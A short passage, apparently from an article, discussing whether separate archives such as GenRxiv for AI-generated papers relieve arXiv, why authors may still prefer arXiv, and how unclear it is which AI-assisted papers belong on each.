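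An amateur who has developed a theory with a chatbot can post it there without taking up a physicist's time on arXiv. Readers who want such work know where to look, and everyone else can ignore it. But the existence of the two archives doesn't prove that either has reduced the load elsewhere, because their authors might not otherwise have submitted to arXiv or a similar server.

Many authors probably have little reason to switch from arXiv to GenRxiv. Physicists and mathematicians read arXiv every day, so an author who wants their attention, or a respectable line on a CV, gains much less from an archive they don't follow. An honest author who labels a paper as AI-generated may move it to GenRxiv, while a paper mill doesn't disclose its use of AI and stays on arXiv. It is also unclear which papers belong on GenRxiv. If a mathematician checks a model's proof line by line and rewrites it, the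 paper could go to either archive, and arXiv's policy allows it.
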